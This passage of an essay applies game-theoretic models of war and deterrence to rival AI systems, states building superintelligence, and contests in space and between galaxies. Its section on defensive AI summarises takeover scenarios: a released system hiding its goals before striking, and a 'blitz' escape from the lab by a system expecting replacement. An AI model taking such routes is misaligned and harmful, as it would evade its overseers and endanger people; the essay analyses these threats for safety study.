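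Powell shows that these problems have a common structure. A side that passes up the chance to strike first gives its rival that chance, so the balance of power immediately shifts against it. For very patient rivals, the threshold for war is also the same. War breaks out if the one-off shift in power, or the gap between striking first and striking second, exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the resources that war destroys. This threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the resources and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. If war destroys half or more, neither the shift nor the gap can be large enough to cause war.

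Even a balance that never shifts may take too many resources to maintain. Suppose two equal systems each hold half the resources and must each devote 12 per cent of the total to defence. Peace leaves each with 38 per cent to use. If a war would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the rest, each system has an even chance of getting 80 per cent and no longer having to arm, so its expected share is 40 per cent. Patient rivals will then fight even if the attacker has no advantage. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

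### Whether AI systems would do better

Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. Clifton counts a conflict as costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved, and treats the systems as maximising expected utility. Such systems can end up in a costly conflict for the following reasons:

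- They have private information that they cannot or will not disclose.
- They cannot commit themselves to a peaceful settlement.
- They cannot divide the prize and cannot settle the matter by lottery.
- They settle into a bad pattern of behaviour although a better one was available, as when two hunters each chase a hare because neither expects help with a stag.
- They misjudge each other's strategies. For example, each may bind itself to accept no less than 60 per cent before learning that the other has done the same.
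- One of them refuses to cooperate because it expects the other to punish cooperation.

Clifton thinks the last of these is implausible and the hunters' mistake is unlikely. The list is meant to be complete apart from a few far-fetched cases. Part of the argument rests on a theorem: if all sides know everything relevant, can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots, they can achieve any outcome that gives each side more than it could secure alone.

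AI systems may be unusually good at overcoming some of the obstacles to a deal. They might let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor that carries out their treaty. A system could also reveal a secret on condition that its rival doesn't exploit it. Suppose A has a hidden weapon that gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning but would be useless once B understood it. A could show B the weapon after B had bound itself to a settlement based on those odds.

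Clifton gives three reasons why capable systems might still fail to reach a deal. Making itself more transparent takes a system time and effort, which it may not be able to spare in a close race. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves. And some facts may be too complicated for even the most capable systems to prove. For example, a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that only a resource-intensive simulation could reveal it.

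The first two obstacles would be worst soon after superintelligence appeared, which is also when the balance of power might be shifting fastest. Rivals that got through those years might find it much easier to keep the peace afterwards.

Partial progress in the ability to commit could make matters worse, because a system that becomes better at binding itself can also make more believable threats, and may make them more often. Even two systems that can commit perfectly can bind themselves to incompatible demands. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which would give people a reason to hand more decisions to AI.

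### Goals that make conflict attractive

So far, each side has cared only about its own resources. A system with certain other goals would lose less from war, or nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake. A spiteful system gets some satisfaction from its rival's losses, which offsets its own losses.

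The bargaining model can include this. Suppose A values its own resources minus s times B's, and that the costs of war are losses of resources. The cost that counts in A's decision falls from a to

(a − sb) / (1 + s).

With costs of 0.1 each and s = 0.5, A's effective cost is 0.033. If B is equally spiteful, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. At s = 1 it disappears, because each rival then minds the other's gain as much as it values its own. In this example, mild spite would not cause a war by itself, but it cuts the room for bluffing and error by two-thirds.

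Clifton describes a related trait, unforgivingness. An unforgiving system would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Two such systems that preferred different settlements would fight even if they understood each other perfectly. Clifton considers extreme spite and unforgivingness unlikely, and worries more that weaker forms of them, along with a preference for risk, would make the other causes of war more dangerous.

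Training could make AI systems spiteful. If developers select the system with the highest score relative to its opponents, a system benefits from an action that loses it one point and its opponent three. It might learn to value the opponent's loss itself, and keep doing so even when there is no score. Systems that learn from human behaviour might also pick up vengefulness that people would not endorse on reflection. Clifton suggests removing training environments that reward these traits, provided this doesn't make the systems less competitive.

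According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, however, rivals may offer worse deals to a system that seems less spiteful, since they have less to fear from it. In the report's assessment, reducing spite is still moderately more likely to help than to harm, partly because spite could keep aligned systems from joining forces against misaligned ones. To deter attacks, a system must also remain willing to retaliate, and designers would need to preserve that willingness without teaching it to enjoy revenge.

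### AI against humanity, and AI against AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein expects such a conflict to be unusually likely to lead to war, for three reasons.

Both sides would struggle to estimate who would win. A percentage score on an AI test doesn't translate into a probability of victory, there has been no war between people and AI to learn from, and people understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions. Many people might also assume that AI will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

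The balance of power would also keep shifting towards AI, perhaps in sudden jumps, as developers add data and computing power and as AI takes over more of the research. Two of the most likely subjects of negotiation would be whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may switch them off. A concession on either would itself change who would win a war.

Finally, the two sides might be unable to limit a war once it started. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or refrain from using gas without a formal agreement, because both recognise the same obvious limit and both would lose something by crossing it. AI systems may have no equivalent of civilians or cities to spare. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice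 only for a side that thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

Goldstein's proposed remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and more trade. People might also give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect.

Much of this changes if both sides are AI systems. They would work at similar speeds and might analyse evidence in similar ways, especially if their developers used similar methods. Neither would likely dismiss the other as a mere tool. But they would still lack a record of past wars, and either could hide an algorithm more easily than an army can hide tanks.

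If both systems double their capability every few months, each one's odds of winning a war may hardly change. But if they take turns in the lead, each will repeatedly have a reason to attack. Suppose the lead changes hands every period, and whichever system is ahead would win a war with probability 0.75. If war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the leader can expect 0.75(1 − d) per period from attacking now, and its rival can expect the same from attacking one period later. For very patient systems, these amounts add up to more than there is to share if d is less than a third, so the condition for peace fails. A rivalry that looks even over several years could therefore be more dangerous than one in which the same system is always slightly ahead.

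Two AI systems might also find it easier to limit a war, because both have data centres, chip factories and power stations. Each could spare the other's facilities in the hope of saving its own. But neither system has a population that its enemy could threaten in return, so the limits that suited both might protect hardware and leave cities exposed.

### Conditions for a stable stalemate

The models give five conditions under which two rivals would have no reason to fight. The last column is for a war that reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 or, in Powell's versions, destroys a fifth of the resources.

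| Condition | What the model requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths | Optimism about victory opens a gap between the two estimates no larger than the total cost of war | At most 20 points |
| Small first-strike gain | Striking first instead of second improves the odds by no more than the total cost of war | At most 20 points |
| Slow shifts of power | The rising side has time to compensate the declining side | A sudden shift of at most about 25 points, if the declining side makes the offers |
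| Costly war | War destroys more than both sides together spend on defence | Combined spending below 20% |
| Divisible stakes | The smallest piece that can change hands is no larger than the bargaining range | Pieces of at most 20% |

If these conditions are met, the rivals avoid war, but their shares can still change. Suppose A holds 60 per cent, and its chance of winning rises gradually from 0.6 to 0.75. The bargaining range moves to 0.65–0.85, so A can demand more. B will give way because a smaller share is still better for it than war. The division stays the same only if A's share remains within 10 percentage points of its chance of winning.

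The conditions also add up, because each narrows the same range of possible deals. If war would destroy 20 points of value, a deal is still possible when striking first gives a 15-point advantage, or when the two sides disagree by 10 points about who would win. When both are present, they total 25 points, which leaves no division that both sides would respect.

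## Attack, defence and deterrence on Earth and in the Solar System

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. During the Cold War it depended on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate effectively after a surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept some of their nuclear missiles on submarines, which the other side could not reliably find. Striking first therefore brought little advantage, and neither side had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

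Even a side that would certainly lose a war can deter an attack. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each hold half of the world's hardware, and A could seize B's half by surprise. If B's surviving weapons could then destroy a share R of the total, A would end up with 1 − R, so A gains from attacking only if R is less than a half. If the attack has an 80 per cent chance of success and failure would leave A with nothing, B needs to be able to destroy only 37.5 per cent of the total to deter it.

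A must also believe that B would retaliate, although retaliating after an attack would no longer help B. An AI system could make its threat more believable by building a weapon that strikes back automatically and that nobody can switch off, but this would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Deterrence between AI systems

An AI system can copy itself much more easily than a government can build submarines. If it hides twenty copies and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives. But the copies may all share a software flaw that lets an attacker disable them together. A copy on a disconnected disk would be safe from this. To retaliate, however, it would need chips, electricity and weapons, which are harder to hide, so deterrence depends more on how much of this hardware survives than on the number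 of copies.

A threat of retaliation also works only if the attacker thinks the victim is likely enough to identify it. An attacker that would gain 0.1 from an attack and lose 0.3 to retaliation holds back only if it puts the chance of being identified above one in three. A missile's launch site is easy to trace, but a software attack is harder to trace because it can pass through other people's computers. With three or more systems, one could also fake an attack by a second on a third so that those two fight.

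Even a victim that traces an attack may not know whether anyone intended it. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, AI systems from several laboratories have mounted cyberattacks on third parties on their own initiative, and Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched one while testing a model. A superintelligence that ran thousands of agents might also lose control of some of them. If one of them attacked a rival, the rival would have to decide whether to treat the attack as an act of war.

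Software attacks also leave little time to respond. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". A rival that expects to lose its weapons within seconds may let a program decide when to retaliate. Suppose two systems each check 1,000 suspicious events a day, and each mistakes a harmless event for an all-out attack only once in a billion times. The chance of an accidental war is then about 7 per cent over a century and 52 per cent over a thousand years. A system whose weapons are sure to survive can avoid this risk, because it has time to investigate before it responds.

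Deterrence works best when both sides know which acts will bring retaliation. Dropping a nuclear bomb would obviously be such an act, but it is less obvious whether stealing a little computing time would be. Suppose A repeatedly takes 1 per cent of B's remaining hardware, and B would lose 5 per cent by retaliating. B loses less by ignoring any single theft than by responding to it, but after 69 thefts it has lost half its hardware. B could avoid this by answering each theft with an equally small one, as long as it notices the thefts.

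### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might use deterrence to keep one another from building a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in such a standoff.

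Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals have reason to stop the project early and could do so fairly easily. If the state can control the superintelligence, it may dominate them, and if it cannot, everyone is in danger. The rivals could blackmail insiders into tampering with the training data, or hack the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. They could also attack a data centre's cooling and power supply or, as a last resort, bomb it.

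The developer would struggle to protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it. A government has little reason to start a project that it expects to lose before seeing the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the result may be a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

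Sabotage also gives a declining state an option that the models of war leave out. The state can stop a rival's rise without fighting a war over everything at stake, which makes a sudden shift of power less dangerous, as long as the rival doesn't respond by starting a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to remain stable without deliberate effort. They propose an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. They also want states to set out the steps of escalation, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes and wider hostilities. They recommend building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to help rivals tell a dangerous project from one that only serves customers. Inspections matter because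 any one rival can disable a project. If five rivals each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will.

Covert sabotage fits poorly into this scheme. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for saboteurs. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure does not learn that its rivals will stop it. Developers may also accuse rivals of causing ordinary failures.

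An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. It argues that the first state to build artificial general intelligence would gain so much that both sides will race to build it. Each would have reason to release an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from getting there first. Because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy, both may race even though they know the technology is dangerous.

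An example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose a state values the stalemate at 50, a superintelligence under its own control at 100, a sabotaged project at 40 and losing control at 0. If it sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control, an uninterrupted race is worth 90, so its rivals can deter it only if they have at least an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. If it sees a 50 per cent risk, the race is worth the same as the stalemate, and any real chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. Now suppose it expects a rival to finish first if it stays out of the race, and values life under that rival at only 10. It will then race even at a 50 per cent risk of losing control.

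*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts much of this. It suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But it argues that a threatened state need not race, because it can sabotage the leader. The temptation to act early is old. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although in both cases the rival was years from matching American power.

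A state that relies on sabotage has to notice the danger in time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI took over AI research and made it ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. At that speed, a rival that would otherwise have had two years to discover and stop a project would have about ten weeks. Detection would be harder still if the decisive advance were a better algorithm, which wouldn't show up in satellite images as a new data centre would.

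The same reasoning could apply to two AI systems that are each trying to build a more capable successor. Each could sabotage the other's training runs, and the balance would hold as long as both could detect those runs. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections that eventually let them develop more capable AI safely, and they do not mean the standoff between states to last for decades.

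### Whether defensive AI could stop a hostile one

Once a hostile system exists, people may need other AI systems to contain it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) describes two ways such a system might try to take over.

In the first, a company releases the system, which makes itself useful while hiding its goals. Businesses and governments come to depend on it, and it gains control of factories and robots. It then strikes all at once, perhaps with engineered diseases or robot armies.

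The second is a "blitz" by a system that may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It escapes from the laboratory and attacks power grids, banks and communications to cause chaos and gain time to gather resources. The attack might well fail, but the system may still try it if it expects its developers to replace it within months, as a declining state may fight before its chances get worse.

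A defensive AI under human control would have to obey the law, while its opponent could spread to hacked servers, spend stolen money and blackmail people. A private security company could do little outside its clients' computers. An AI police force could act only after a crime and only within its own country, and an army or secret service that acted abroad might start a war. The police could not stop a hostile system that was able to take over without breaking any law. The defenders would have some advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities. Neither these advantages nor the legal limits would matter much between two superintelligences that both ignored human law.

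otto.barten and Martin recommend several overlapping defences, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent defences, each of which misses 20 per cent of attacks. Only 0.8 per cent get through. But an attacker may have a choice of methods, and success with any one of them may be enough for a takeover. If it can try five methods, each against three such defences, its chance of success rises to about 4 per cent. If even one method faces only a single defence, the chance is over 20 per cent.

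According to speculative estimates, attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, while the balance in physical defence depends on the circumstances. These estimates concern threats to people. A superintelligence that did not depend on people would have little to fear from a biological virus, so it might care much more about the security of its software and power supply.

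In the replies, the commenter Seth Herd objected that Barten's kind of defence would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that could invent and plan at a superhuman level. Herd thought the defence would still provide months or years of safety, which might be crucial. Barten answered that people imagine very different levels of AI power and different kinds of attack, and might agree on whether attackers or defenders would win once they had settled on a scenario. Until then, Barten would plan for both possibilities. Herd's objection is strongest if the attacker is far more capable than the defender, and it leaves open which side has the advantage if both are superintelligent.

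### The Sun's energy

Two systems that hold each other in check on Earth may lose that balance once one of them expands into space. Almost all the energy in the Solar System comes from the Sun, and Earth receives very little of it. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc with an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance of 149.6 million kilometres. The Sun's total output is therefore

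4πd² / πr² = 4(d/r)² ≈ 2.2 billion

times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

A Dyson swarm is a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm that caught only a millionth of the Sun's output would still collect about 2,200 times as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth. Rivals could therefore compete in three stages, first for Earth, then for the Sun's energy and finally for other stars, and a stalemate in one stage would not determine the outcome of the next.

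A swarm could grow very quickly if its collectors powered the mines and factories that made more collectors. If a system started with one square kilometre of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun and doubled their area every year, they would catch as much sunlight as Earth does after 27 years, and all of the Sun's light after another 31. The swarm would cover less than a thousandth of its final area for the first 48 of those 58 years. If the area doubled every month instead, the whole process would take less than five years.

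The first system to start building solar collectors could end up with most of the sunlight. If both systems grow at the same rate, a lead of three doublings gives the leader 89 per cent of the Sun's output by the time all of it is captured. The follower could make up the gap by starting with eight times as many collectors as the leader did, but the longer it waits, the more it needs. The leader could also place collectors closer to the Sun and shade those of its rival.

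Nobody has built a self-replicating factory in space, and shortages of rare materials or waste heat could slow a swarm's growth. Growth on Earth might also settle the contest first. Humanity uses about 1/9,000 as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight, so an economy on Earth could double its energy use about thirteen times before the two were equal. A rival that was several doublings behind by then might already have lost.

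Building a swarm could be especially dangerous at the start, because the collectors would be few and fragile and a rival facing decline would have a strong reason to attack them. The builder would therefore have a reason to disguise the project, for example as a power supply for asteroid mining.

Space could also make deterrence easier. A system with weapons near several planets and asteroids would be hard to disarm in a single attack. A projectile travelling at 10 kilometres a second would take almost six months to cover the distance from the Sun to Earth, which might give the victim plenty of time to respond if it detected the projectile early. Software attacks could still arrive at the speed of light, unless the distant weapons ignored outside messages.

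### Whether defenders have to expand too

The essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that defenders may have to expand into space. People might confine their defensive AI to Earth because they don't want to colonise space, or because the police force or army running it has no mandate to. A hostile system that escaped into space could then use the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or to steer a large asteroid towards the planet. The essay concludes that if resources can bring a decisive strategic advantage, defenders must gather enough to defeat any weapon anyone could build from the rest. It applies the same reasoning to scientific discoveries that could lead to weapons.

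A commenter replied that structures in space are easy to destroy. A system on Earth might wreck a giant laser with a projectile that took far fewer resources to build, so Earth could have the advantage until the system in space became much more powerful. The essay's author tended to agree, but answered that the attacker could build its weapon further away.

If the essay is right, even a system that has no other use for space has a reason to expand, because it can't be sure that its rival will stay on Earth. Two such systems might race for the asteroids even if both would prefer not to. They could avoid this by agreeing to expand at the same rate, or by inspecting each other's launches.

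### Whether a lead in launches could shut rivals out

SpaceX already dominates access to space. It carried about 75 per cent of everything sent there in 2025, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Cambridge. In the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026), the company's own figure is more than 80 per cent of the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. In a discussion introduced in Forethought's research newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider why the American share could reach about 99 per cent once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use this lead to lock rivals out.

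A competitor could shut others out of space by filling the orbits around Earth with debris after launching its own machines. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that debris now destroys about one launch in two million on its way through low orbit. If the expected number of destructive collisions for a rocket is E, its chance of getting through is e^(−E). At E = 10, about one rocket in 22,000 would get through.

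Reaching that level would take about 59,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized pellets, according to Forethought's formula. The research note gives a tenth of this amount, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes. The larger figure is about 27 times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025, and would require nearly 400 Starship flights carrying 150 tonnes each.

Forethought thinks the real requirement could be 10 to 1,000 times larger, because the estimate assumes that every pellet is the ideal size and that every hit is fatal. Thin layers of shielding can break up small fragments before they do serious damage. Other countries would also notice hundreds of rockets full of pellets, and could bomb the launch sites or send up their own spacecraft before the orbits filled. An actor strong enough to overcome this resistance could probably take over Earth directly.

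A more practical method might be to shoot down rivals' rockets as they climb. The United States is considering satellites that could do this to missiles, as part of its Golden Dome defence programme. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) compares them to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan to put missile interceptors into orbit. Cheaper launches have made such a system easier to build, but it would still need to be very large, because an interceptor in low orbit is out of reach of any given launch site most of the time. If only one in a hundred is within reach at any moment, stopping ten missiles fired together would take at least a thousand interceptors.

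Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or attacking American launch sites. They might also catch up, but Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that competitors are years behind Starship, whose launches could become cheap and frequent enough for large orbital data centres within three to five years if development stays roughly on track. Such a lead could be decisive if factories in space doubled every few months, but it might not matter much if industry there grew slowly.

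Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but hold back from using it. Its rivals might not want to rely on that restraint, because satellites that could stop every rocket could also stop nuclear missiles and so take away their second-strike capability. That would give them a reason to attack the satellite system before it was complete.

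## Attack and defence between stars and galaxies

Rivals that survive the contest for the Solar System could settle other stars and later other galaxies. Attacks would then take years, or even millions of years, to arrive. The AI researcher Millidge (2025) argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that this strongly favours the defender. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a galaxy about 2.5 million light years away. Each galaxy has a single AI civilisation that controls most of its energy and has nothing important left to invent. Millidge concludes that the attacker would use more resources on the war than it could gain by winning.

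### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because no signal can travel ahead of its light. Millidge supposes that an attacker combines the output of many stars into a beam of 10^35 watts, about as much as 260 million Suns produce. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10^32 joules. If the whole beam hit the planet, that would take

2.2 × 10^32 / 10^35 ≈ 0.002 seconds.

Millidge gives a figure of 10 microseconds, and Rob Wiblin, who retold the argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives "a few microseconds". The correct figure is two milliseconds, which is hundreds of times longer but would be just as fatal.

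A bigger problem is diffraction, which makes every beam spread. If light of wavelength λ leaves a mirror of width D, then at a distance L the beam has a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL / D.

Millidge suggests that emitters thousands of kilometres wide could focus nearly all their power on a spot with a radius of a few hundred kilometres. But a beam with a wavelength of one micrometre, sent from a 1,000-kilometre-wide mirror in Andromeda, would have a radius of 29 million kilometres when it reached the Milky Way, about a fifth of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Earth would receive one part in 20 million of the power.

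The anonymous critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises this objection but exaggerates it. It says the attacker would need an emitter at least 10^14 metres wide. The formula gives an emitter width of about 10^11 metres, or two-thirds of an AU, for a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres. A civilisation that can use a whole galaxy's energy could probably build an array of synchronised lasers that wide.

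Even if only one part in 20 million of the wide beam's 10^35 watts hit Earth, that would be about 28 billion times the sunlight the planet receives, enough to blow it apart in half a day. A Dyson swarm might be as large as Earth's orbit, so most of a wide beam's power would hit it. Diffraction therefore greatly increases the energy needed to attack small targets, but it does little to protect a civilisation that lives around its stars.

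Moving targets are much safer. The attacker sees a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A space habitat that changes its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of those 5 million years ends up about 1,000 AU from where the attacker expects it. This alone wouldn't save it, because a beam of 10^35 watts could cover a circle with a radius of 1,000 AU in about 13 hours, delivering about 60 billion joules to each square metre, which is enough to vaporise a metre of steel.

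A velocity change of 1 kilometre per second would move the habitat about 17 light years and make the area to search a million times larger. Searching that area for a single habitat would take about 1,500 years. Covering the whole face of the galaxy would take about 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Diffraction hardly affects these times, because a narrower beam has to be pointed at more places but needs less time on each.

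### Projectiles and invasion ships

A projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light can search for its target on the way and correct its course. But the light from its launch reaches the defender first. At 90 per cent of light speed, the projectile needs 2.78 million years to cross 2.5 million light years, so the defender has up to 280,000 years of warning (Millidge says 250,000). At 99 per cent of light speed, the warning is about 25,000 years.

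The defender gets this much time only if it notices the launch. Otherwise it has to find a cold, dark object in flight, and Millidge suggests placing sensors far outside the galaxy for this. The object's speed would help the defender. Garner, Lakhtakia and colleagues (2017), in *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed*, calculate that the peak radar echo from a spacecraft near light speed is many orders of magnitude stronger when it is approaching than when it is receding. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, find that a very fast object would also scatter the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe, which might make it detectable from far away.

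A defender that spots a projectile can deflect it instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a projectile will probably never hit anything if it misses its target. A laser could blind the projectile's sensors and push it off course by burning material off one side.

The critique argues that this would take more than a nudge. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile by 100 kilometres, starting when it is one light-hour away, would take about 10^20 joules. But accelerating the projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes at least 1.2 × 10^26 joules, about a million times as much.

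This comparison slightly overstates the defender's advantage. If the defender first sees the projectile at a distance of one light-hour, the image is already an hour old. A laser fired at once would meet the projectile only about 210 seconds before impact, instead of the 4,000 seconds assumed in the critique. The push would have to be 19 times as strong, but the attacker would still have used about 60,000 times as much energy as the defender.

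The attacker could split the projectile into fragments. At this speed, even a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. The outcome might then depend less on energy than on how many objects the defender can track and hit at once.

Invasion ships must also slow down. To brake from 90 per cent of light speed, a rocket with an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed would need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel per tonne of ship. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against the thin gas between stars, needs no fuel. But both methods give off radiation that the defender could see, and the ships would arrive without industry. Millidge therefore expects invaders to come late in a war, as small self-replicating machines that hide in the wreckage and build weapons there.

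### What the defence costs

Millidge's ideal defender takes most of the hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats, which burn it in fusion reactors and change course at random. It keeps spare factories and sensors switched off in obscure orbits and hides enough weapons to strike back. Retaliation would reach the attacker millions of years later, so it would deter only a very patient system. But an impatient system would have little reason to attack, since the gains from conquest would take at least as long to arrive.

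The critique points out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so an attacker could still see them. This matters little across 2.5 million light years, because the attacker sees only where the habitats used to be. The critique's objection to Millidge's idea of sheltering behind a black hole is stronger, since the hole's gravity would bend some of the beam into the shelter.

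Dispersal also slows thought. Light crosses a computer the size of Earth in about 0.04 seconds, but takes more than eight minutes to travel between two computers 1 AU apart. An AI civilisation that wanted to think quickly would therefore have a strong reason to stay compact. But it couldn't wait for a laser attack before dispersing, because it couldn't detect the beam before it arrived. The civilisations worth attacking would be those that stayed compact, which some might do if they thought an attack was too unlikely to justify dispersing.

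### What the argument assumes

The critique calls Millidge's reasoning circular because it starts with two equal sides. Equality is more plausible if both have discovered everything useful, since an older civilisation then has no technological lead, but it may still be larger. A rival with a thousand galaxies could put a thousand times as many resources into an attack as a defender with one could put into defence. That might not be enough to beat a defender with a 60,000-fold advantage, but it would easily overcome a tenfold advantage.

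Millidge also treats each galaxy as a single actor. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so distant regions might diverge and fight each other. The essay sets aside cyberattacks too, on the grounds that cryptography favours the defender.

Known physics is another assumption. Travel faster than light would remove the delays on which the defence depends.

The attacker's goals matter as well. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible would end up with fewer if it spent its energy attacking a well-defended galaxy, but a spiteful system might keep up a bombardment forever. Millidge thinks the bombardment could use a small but noticeable share of the attacker's energy, so even modest spite might be enough to sustain it.

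### Wars within one galaxy

Defence is weaker over shorter distances. The table shows how old an attacker's information is when its beam arrives, how far a target moves in that time after changing its speed by 1 kilometre per second, and the longest possible warning of a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed.

| Distance | Age of information | Target's movement | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
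| Earth to the Sun | 17 minutes | 1,000 km | 55 seconds |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 1.8 AU | 6 months |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 42 AU | 11 years |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 17 light years | 280,000 years |

The area an attacker has to search grows with the square of the distance, so at 100 light years it is about 600 million times smaller than at Andromeda's distance. The full output of one star like the Sun could cover it in about 600 years, and a thousand such stars could do so in seven months. Diffraction is also not much of an obstacle at this distance, since the beam from a 1,000-kilometre mirror would have a radius of only about 1,150 kilometres.

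A defender inside the Solar System would have very little time to respond. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, warns that energy beams might cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross Earth.

Gas and dust help defenders somewhat. Yurtsever and Wilkinson put the safe speed for a spacecraft inside a galaxy at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light. Defenders 100 light years away would have up to 50 years of warning of a projectile that kept to this limit, compared with about 11 years at 90% of the speed of light. Millidge thinks defence keeps a small advantage even at this scale.

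*3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a star system with a Dyson swarm could use only a fifth of its energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth, to hold off an equal attacker using all of its own. Clouds of debris would absorb the first shots, and the defender could rebuild with fewer resources than the attacker would need to keep firing. An attacker 100 light years away would have to wait a century after its strike landed to see whether it had worked. By then, a machine economy that doubled every year could have recovered from almost any loss.

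If defence takes a fifth of the resources that attack does, a star system could resist at most five attackers with resources equal to its own, each spending everything it had. A stalemate between many star systems would therefore depend on whether neighbours could form larger coalitions. Every system would also have to maintain its debris clouds and keep watch in peacetime, because a laser beam could arrive at any moment.

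Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses Cold War thinking to ask whether an alien civilisation would destroy another merely because it might become a threat. A million civilisations scattered evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker would act on information at least 400 years old. To escape punishment, it would have to find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. If it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, the chance that someone strikes back is

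1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5 per cent.

With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it is 34 per cent.

An attacker that only wanted to be safe might find this risk too high, but one that wanted resources might not. Suppose two systems hold one star each. If an attack gives the aggressor an 81.5 per cent chance of ending up with both stars and an 18.5 per cent chance of losing everything, it would hold 1.63 stars on average. A system that values stars in proportion to their number would attack unless the war itself used up resources worth more than 0.63 of a star. To deter such a system, the defender has to ensure that conquest would use up enough of the attacker's resources, as well as being risky.

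### Catastrophes that spread by themselves

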